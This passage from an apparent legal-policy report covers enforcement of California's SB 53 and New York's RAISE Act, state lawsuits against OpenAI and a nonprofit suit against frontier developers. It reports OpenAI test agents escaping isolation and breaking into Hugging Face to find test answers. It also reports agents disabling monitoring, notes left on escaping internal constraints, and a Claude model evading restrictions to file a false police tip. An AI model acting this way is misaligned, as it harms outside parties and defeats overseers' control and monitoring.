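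| Delay | EPCRA, at the 1986 rate | SB 53, if the missing report is one violation | SB 53, if each day is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $25,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 40 days | $1 million | $1 million | $40 million |
| 365 days | $9.1 million | $1 million | $365 million |

If the missing report counts as a single violation, SB 53 allows the larger penalty for the first 39 days. After 40 days, EPCRA's maximum is larger and keeps rising, while SB 53's stays the same. At today's inflation-adjusted rates, EPCRA's maximum would pass SB 53's in less than three weeks and exceed $18 million for the year.

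For a developer just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and the $9.1 million in about four hours, so the penalty would be small even under EPCRA's method. Counting SB 53 violations by the day would raise the penalty to $365 million, nearly a week's revenue. Mowshowitz wrote that avoiding the fine alone would not justify delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day. He saw more value in being able to tell people that OpenAI appeared to have broken the law.

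The best way to count violations may differ by duty. A developer must publish its report on a model no later than the day of release, which suggests that missing the deadline is one violation. The duty to comply with a framework continues while the framework is in force, so the Attorney General would have a better argument for counting each day of a breach. A system card with five false statements might contain one violation or five. The Legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the state. But Congress expressly included a daily count in EPCRA, and a California court might hesitate to read one into a law that lacks it, especially when that could multiply the maximum penalty by 365.

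For GPT-5.3-Codex, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if the state proved a single failure to follow the framework, and $2 million if it also proved one misleading statement. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum would exceed $100 million for a breach that lasted just over three months.

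## State attorneys general and the OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. The intrusion was far more serious than anything the Midas Project had alleged in February, yet California concluded that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State attorneys general turned instead to older laws against deceiving consumers.

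### Who noticed, and when

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later court filing, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and disclosed it publicly in mid-July. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A week later, it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services. At about the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its own full report on August 26.

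OpenAI and the states give different accounts of how the company found out about the intrusion. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", although Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. The California Attorney General's Office states in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd on their own network without realizing it was an attack on another company. But most people who read the July statement would have concluded that OpenAI caught the problem itself.

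### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 usually gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it meets any one of the definition's four parts.

| Part of the definition | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
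| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed kinds of event, but the known harm was far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

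The fourth part is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. Two of its conditions look easy enough to meet. Agents that attack another company for days without supervision seem to show an increased risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not an escape from its own controls.

The deception condition is harder to meet. An agent that gets out through a software flaw has defeated its developer's controls but has not obviously deceived anyone. Other episodes fit the wording better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Even there, the developer would be the first to judge whether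 the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the intrusion below the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of a definition that legislators had deliberately narrowed. The California Legislature's September 2025 analysis lists, among the late changes to the bill, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

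A harm requirement spares developers and the state from arguing over every malfunction. But it excludes near misses, which a regulator would most like to study before a worse incident happens. EPCRA requires emergency notice after any large enough leak, even if no one is exposed to the chemical. A comparable AI rule might require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computers.

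OpenAI was free to report the intrusion to the state anyway, but such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot learn from the state's files whether it did.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original, broader proposal, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting without a user's request. The July intrusion would probably have qualified, though OpenAI could have argued that it had asked the agents to hack something. OpenAI said in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

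### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

On August 3, fifteen attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). None of the fifteen states had a frontier AI law like California's. The attorneys general suggested that OpenAI might have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws, but they did not name a statute or identify a statement that had deceived anyone.

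Their most useful demand was probably for OpenAI to preserve evidence. They listed eleven classes of records, which covered:

- the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, and the company's internal reviews and public statements about it
- earlier cases in which its models had got into other people's systems
- notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, explaining how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints
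- staff complaints and recommendations about safeguards for testing
- the employees who knew about any of this

The letter put OpenAI on notice that lawsuits were likely, and a court can penalize a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. The letter did not entitle the states to see these records. SB 53's rule on keeping unredacted documents would not cover most of what the attorneys general listed.

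The list also shows how much the attorneys general relied on insiders. They took the account of the notes from a July 24 Reuters report, in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. That would protect more people than SB 53, whose main protection is limited to employees who work on critical safety risks, but the letter gives employees no new right to sue.

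Finally, they told OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The request is understandable after an evaluation that ended in a real break-in, but a developer that stopped testing would have less to report and would know less about what it was releasing. OpenAI ran the July test with its usual safeguards reduced to measure the most its models could do, and developers need such results to rate a model's cyber risk and describe it honestly in a system card. In its August report, OpenAI planned to make the tests safer rather than end them, promising more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

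Alabama, one of the letter's signatories, opened its own investigation on August 24, the state Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California, which had not signed the letter, filed a lawsuit.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The complaint's caption cites the state's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that law could still play a part in the case because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another law.

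Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. If Bonta can prove this, the case will show that a state can punish a false statement about what happens inside an AI company even when the company did not have to report the resulting incident.

OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to Xinhua, California alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference does not prove that OpenAI broke a disclosure duty, because SB 53 would have required it to report an incident that hurt nobody only if the fourth part of the definition applied. The public may therefore learn little about such incidents even from a developer that complies fully with the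 law.

The investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, so the state will probably use the lawsuit to seek much of what it failed to get before filing.

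### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the intrusion. The Florida Attorney General's Office names five OpenAI companies and Altman personally in its *Complaint* (2026). It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, fostered addiction among minors and gave false answers.

The state's main claim is under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. To prove deception, the state must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, but it need not show that customers relied on a particular advertisement. To obtain civil penalties, it must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. To hold Altman, the chief executive, liable, it must connect him personally to the deception.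 It alleges that he directed or approved the conduct and chose which ChatGPT features to release.

OpenAI is likely to argue that much of its marketing was too general to mislead anyone. Courts usually assume that reasonable buyers discount vague praise for a product. A statement to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is more specific than a slogan about benefiting humanity, so it should be easier for the state to challenge.

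Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit's ten counts also include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. State prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation, which they opened after reading a gunman's ChatGPT logs from before a fatal shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida has not yet proved its civil claims in court.

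Florida can gather evidence more easily than California. ChatGPT is a public product, so the state can compare the advertisements with users' conversations and with outside tests. Florida cites, for example, a review of 47,000 conversations that found wildly false claims. California has to prove what OpenAI knew about its internal experiments, and the company holds most of that evidence.

On October 14, attorneys general in eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, all eight allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. This makes a company's internal testing relevant in an ordinary consumer case, because it may mislead buyers if it calls a product safe after rushing the tests.

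### General deception law against a dedicated disclosure law

General deception law applies to far more companies and harms than SB 53 because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue and does not require a catastrophe. A state with no AI law can use it immediately, as Florida did. It covers developers' formal safety documents as well as the vague reassurances they give in interviews and advertisements.

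The weakness of a deception claim is that it normally depends on something the company said or misleadingly left out. Bonta would have had a much weaker claim against a developer that had promised nothing about how it monitors its test environments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and risk reports, which an attorney general can then use in a deception case. OpenAI could also argue that its statements about internal research did not influence anyone's decision to use ChatGPT. The nuisance claim avoids both problems because it concerns the danger OpenAI created, not its statements.

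Bonta is also seeking remedies beyond civil penalties, the only remedy SB 53 expressly provides. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and take away profits from the alleged violations. The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant faces up to $2,500 per violation, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. With a million customers, that method would make the maximum $5 billion, although a judge could order far less.

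Such a wide range makes the law hard to plan around. A developer can read SB 53 and list most of what it has to publish, but it is much harder to predict whether a judge in one of fifty states will find a sentence about "robust" monitoring misleading. Public nuisance rulings are even less predictable. A California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out one over opioid marketing in 2021. A cautious company might respond by saying less about safety, unless a disclosure law required it to say more.

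Politics may affect which companies the states pursue. Most attorneys general are elected, and many later run for higher office. All fifteen who signed the August letter were Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat, so officials in both parties were concerned about the intrusion. But some of the states' public statements went beyond the known facts. Alabama's announcement called the event a "massive" data breach, although Hugging Face had found that the agents accessed five customer datasets. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company said it was an internal prototype it never meant to release.

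OpenAI complains that California singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It has a point, since other developers have had incidents too, but none had disclosed an attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face. Even under SB 53, a dedicated disclosure law, the attorney general decides whom to sue for penalties. EPCRA made enforcement less dependent on officials by letting any person sue over certain missing reports.

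### Incidents that the developer has not noticed

On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

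The false tip injured nobody, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report. Even for a serious incident, the law's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that takes two months to notice can therefore file on day 75 and still be on time, and even an honest developer can't report an incident it never notices.

A count of reported incidents can therefore make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and notices 30, while another has 50 and notices 45. If both report every incident they notice, the second reports 50 percent more despite having half as many. Four nonprofits used Anthropic's candor against it in a similar way, citing the false tip alongside OpenAI's intrusion in a November suit against five AI developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief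 for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Victims will not reliably discover incidents that AI companies fail to disclose. Hugging Face is a technology company, and its security team noticed the intrusion and reconstructed what the agents had done. But the false tip in Philadelphia was marked as spam, and a police department has little reason to ask whether spam came from an AI company's test.

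Higher penalties for failing to report would not solve this, and could discourage a developer from looking for incidents it would then have to disclose. A duty to monitor would address it more directly. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, but sets no minimum standard for doing so. Lawmakers could require developers to log what their agents do on outside systems and review the logs within a fixed time. The logs would have to be out of the agents' reach, because OpenAI found that some of its agents could switch off the monitoring.

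## New York's RAISE Act and its oversight office

New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as SB 53 but puts a dedicated state office in charge of them. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must register with the office, pay its costs and follow any rules it writes. The Act does not let the office examine a developer's records.

### Penalties after the 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. The revision, known in New York as a chapter amendment, became law in March 2026. It repealed and replaced the original text, so many published descriptions of the Act are out of date. Under the original text, a developer could owe up to $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amendment cut both maximums by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million, as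 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

New York's penalty clause differs from California's mainly in its higher maximum for later violations. Suppose the developer in the earlier example skips its $200,000 round of testing before four releases and lies about it each time, with a 5 percent chance that all four lies are discovered together. It could owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, for expected penalties of $200,000 and $500,000. Both are less than the $800,000 it saves, so neither would deter it. Under New York's original maximums, it could have owed $100 million, for an expected penalty of $5 million.

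Even the $10 million depends on the second lie counting as a "subsequent" violation, although nobody had yet caught the first. The Act doesn't define the term, and the developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it occurs after a court has penalized an earlier one. If it won that argument, it would owe no more than it would in California.

A developer that operates in New York without registering, or that registers with false information, can owe a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct this. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The daily penalty may also weaken the state's position in more important cases, because legislators wrote one for registration but not for safety reports. That gives a court a good reason to treat a missing safety report as a single violation, however late it is.

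The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action, so only the state can sue a developer under it for failing to publish its framework. But the Act preserves people's rights under other laws, so a customer harmed by a false safety claim could still sue under New York's general law against deceptive practices.

### The 72-hour deadline

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a developer from delaying its report by leaving an investigation unfinished. As in California, the reporting period still doesn't start until the developer learns of the incident. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose imminent danger.

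New York also uses California's narrow definition of an incident, so the July intrusion at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified. The repealed version was broader. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it covered unauthorized access, misuse of a model and critical control failures, and the intrusion could plausibly have counted as a control failure.

The Act may also exclude some incidents on geographic grounds. In the text published by the New York State Senate, it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a limit that SB 53 does not have. A developer could argue that a prototype it built and used only in San Francisco falls outside the law, though the argument would fail if staff in a New York office also used it.

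### What the office can do

The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services and is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It must review the incident reports that developers file and may review those from the public. It also receives quarterly summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. From January 2028, it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized incident totals and any changes it recommends to the law.

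The Act does not authorize DIGIT to inspect a developer's premises, issue a subpoena or demand test logs. DIGIT's parent department examines banks and insurers under other statutes, but the Act does not extend those powers to AI developers. Each large developer must name a contact to receive the state's questions, but the Act does not require that person to answer them.

DIGIT's power to make rules could partly make up for this. DIGIT may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act already requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and DIGIT could define "in detail", which no California agency has express authority to do. It might require each developer to state which tests it ran, on which version of the model and with how many attempts. A developer that wanted to lie would then have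 to invent more facts, any of which an employee or a later document could contradict.

The Act refers to reporting and publication, so a developer would have a stronger case against a DIGIT rule that let inspectors in than against one that required another form. Detailed rules can also become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favors mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a reason for DIGIT to specify what developers must report about their tests but let them choose the tests.

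Registration should show outsiders which developers the law covers, which can be hard to tell under SB 53. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and developers have until January 1 to register. DIGIT must publish a list of those that do. A company on the list could hardly deny later that the law applies to it, and critics can ask why a competitor is missing. Registration also reveals who owns the company, but it doesn't cover safety tests.

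Large developers pay DIGIT's costs in proportional shares. New York City's consumer department, by contrast, received no new money to enforce the city's hiring-algorithm law.

DIGIT is starting small, however. On September 21, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). That experience is useful for someone who will handle corporate filings, but the office will also need people who can tell whether a developer's tests support its conclusions.

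Some of that expertise could come from a new state AI research center, which has $55 million in backing, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). CBS News reported in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) that the center's researchers will study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them. They could test released models, but the RAISE Act gives them no access to unreleased ones.

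### The Attorney General's unit

On November 17, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), a team to enforce the Act. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit. James was still hiring for it at the time, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

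The two bodies have different powers. ASSET's power to demand records comes from the state's Executive Law, which allows the Attorney General to subpoena documents when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business.

| | DIGIT | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Receives them from developers | Receives them if DIGIT passes them on |
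| Rules | Can add reporting and publication duties | No power under the Act |
| A developer's internal records | No power to demand them under the Act | Can subpoena them under the Executive Law |
| Penalties | $1,000 a day for registration failures, after a hearing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, through a court |

DIGIT will therefore receive the reports, but only the Attorney General can demand the evidence behind them. The Act requires DIGIT only to "consider" sending reports to the Attorney General where appropriate. Under the repealed version, developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General directly.

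Even so, New York's arrangement is clearer than California's, because it expressly allows the office to share internal-use summaries as well as incident reports. Those summaries could help expose a false statement. If a developer privately told DIGIT in March that a model could evade its monitoring, then published a system card in April calling the monitoring reliable, the contradiction would give ASSET a reason to issue a subpoena. DIGIT is well placed to notice such contradictions because it will routinely hold both documents, but comparing them would not expose a developer that told the same lie in both.

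The state still depends on insiders to report that kind of lie. In September, James's office invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The RAISE Act itself has no whistleblower protections.

According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), ASSET's other work will involve laws on chatbots and suicide, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. Cases under these laws may take up much of the unit's time because they have identifiable victims who complain.

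### Whether incident reports should stay confidential

New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website about AI failures, criticizes the Act in its headline for keeping the incident reports from the public. Chemical plants have no similar general exemption, since the TRI publishes each plant's figures under its name.

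Security is a good reason to keep an incident report confidential for the first few weeks. A useful report might explain how a thief reached a model's weights or how a model got around its controls, and publishing it before the developer fixes the flaw could help someone repeat the attack. The case for confidentiality is weaker once the flaw is fixed.

The other argument is that a developer may tell the state more if it does not expect journalists and plaintiffs to read the report. This fear is reasonable, since Anthropic's published account of its own incidents has already appeared in a lawsuit against it. But New York's exemption offers less protection than it may appear to. DIGIT can give the report to the Attorney General, who can sue the company that wrote it. The Act also does not prevent a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy in a private lawsuit. A careful lawyer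 would therefore still edit the report with the Attorney General and plaintiffs in mind.

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking either the developers or DIGIT. If the 2028 report counts four incidents, readers won't know whether one company had all four, whether the developers described them honestly or whether DIGIT asked any questions. State auditors were able to expose New York City's weak review of hiring-tool audits because those audits were public, but repeating DIGIT's review of incident reports would require access to its files. The State Comptroller might get that access through an audit of the office, but journalists and researchers would not.

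DIGIT may be able to reduce this problem by issuing a rule. The Act lets it require developers to report or publish certain information, including information from after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could require a public account 90 days after an incident, without details of any unfixed flaw. This would address most of the security concern, though developers that feared lawsuits would still have a reason to write cautiously.

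Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing the reports confidentially with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then compare a developer's statements, and another state's attorney general might act if New York's did not. Because the reports would stay confidential, the public would still have to trust those officials.

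### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge these laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge, although StateScoop describes the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

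A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy" and warned against a patchwork of conflicting laws. That warning applies less to the frontier laws than to AI regulation in general, because the three states' texts largely match. A developer can publish one framework for all three states but must meet New York's shorter reporting deadline and prepare for Illinois's audits.

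Congress could override the state laws. The most direct proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would prohibit states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, the leading developers would face federal audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It was still a discussion draft in mid-November.

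In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unless it passes first, the bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both houses. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the state patchwork to survive the midterms but think a federal standard could follow. Trump would have to sign such a standard into law, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

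The June draft would stop states from enforcing existing laws as well as passing new ones. If it became law, James could not seek the RAISE Act's penalties for three years, and DIGIT could not enforce its rules during that time. General laws against deception would probably survive because they don't target AI development, but a developer might argue that a suit over its internal tests does.

The exchange might still make false statements easier to detect, because federal auditors could look inside a developer and DIGIT can't. But it would leave enforcement of the disclosure duties to the federal government, whose enforcement of pollution law has often changed with the administration. If federal officials ignored a bad audit, no state could act under its own frontier law.

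Congress could keep the states involved by building on a provision in the RAISE Act. DIGIT may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as New York's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard satisfies New York's reporting duty but must send DIGIT copies of its reports. If it breaches that standard, it also violates New York law.

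## The nonprofits' suit under California's Unfair Competition Law

On November 12, 2026, four days before California's attorney general sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court. No state AI law gives such groups an express right to sue. The nonprofits relied on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which the attorney general also used. The UCL covers business practices of every kind, and some private plaintiffs can enforce it.

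Private plaintiffs have also tried other routes. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident described asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show adequate safety measures. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and fear of a future disaster rarely qualifies. An ethics watchdog sued the Trump administration for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Such a suit can obtain only information the government already holds.

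### Three branches and a limit on who may sue

The UCL bans business practices that are "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent", and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of these. Under the "unlawful" branch, a practice that breaks almost any federal, state or local law also breaks the UCL. The "unfair" branch can cover conduct that no specific law forbids. Courts have never settled on one test for it in consumer cases, though many weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges may not use this branch to condemn what the Legislature has clearly permitted. Under the "fraudulent" branch, the plaintiff must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

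Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything, so the UCL worked much like a citizen-suit law. In November 2004, voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice. The loss can be small. In *Kwikset* (2011), the state Supreme Court let shoppers sue over locks with a false "Made in U.S.A." label because they had paid for locks they would not otherwise have bought. Public prosecutors do not have to show any loss.

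Under the UCL, a private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction and restitution (the return of money or property that the defendant took), but not damages or civil penalties. A judge can forbid a practice that a company only proposes to engage in, which matters in a case about models that do not exist yet.

### What the four groups want

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint attacks five practices:

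- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to control

The groups argue that these practices create a public nuisance, a harm to public health and enjoyment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California normally lets a private party sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special harm not shared by the rest of the public. Because the groups bring the nuisance claim through the UCL, they must meet the lost-money test instead.

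The complaint relies on evidence from the intrusion at Hugging Face, later incidents involving several developers' agents, and the executives' warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The Hawaii plaintiff used the same remark but conceded that Altman was probably joking.

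EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the groups want. One would bar the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than the most capable ones they had on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

The suit therefore aims to stop development, as stated in the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). It is not a disclosure case, because none of the five practices is a failure to publish a framework, report an incident or describe a risk truthfully. A developer could lose without having made a false statement, and its own frank warnings about risk would help the plaintiffs win. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL, and its opening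 paragraphs do not mention SB 53.

Enforcing the first order would still require checking what happens inside a company. The court would need to know how capable each defendant's unreleased models were on November 12, and someone would have to test later models against them. The court would also need a definition of "more capable", since a new model can be better at programming but no better at biology.

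State officials have asked for similar orders. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to forbid self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

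Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no ruling or response in court as of November 13. Defendants in California normally have 30 days from service to respond, so their first filings were due around mid-December at the earliest.

### Whether the groups have lost money

All four groups claim they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from each company's models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Federal courts have become reluctant to accept this kind of injury as a basis for suing. In a 2024 case about an abortion drug, the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot gain standing to sue merely by spending money.

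California's courts are more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and responding to the policy. The state Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money or property because the association was responding to a threat to its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count.

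Irreplaceable says it moved resources away from other work, which fits this precedent fairly well. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, because it exists to work on AI risk and would spend its money on that whatever the defendants did. The defendants can therefore argue that it diverted nothing. Each defendant can also argue that its own conduct cost the groups nothing, because they would have spent the same amount in response to the other four companies.

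Even if the groups have standing, they face the larger obstacle that California judges may decline to hear a UCL claim that would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. Deciding how capable AI may become is close to both. The Legislature has also chosen to regulate frontier development through disclosure, and the defendants will probably argue that this choice permits them to continue. That argument may fail, because SB 53 does not say that development is lawful however dangerous it is, but the Legislature's choice still gives a cautious judge another reason to refuse such a broad order. A court would be more likely to order something specific, such as better isolation of test environments.

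The defendants could not easily settle by agreeing to slow down together. Bot Mutiny notes that CBS News has reported on a separate private suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to do that.

### Whether a private plaintiff can borrow SB 53

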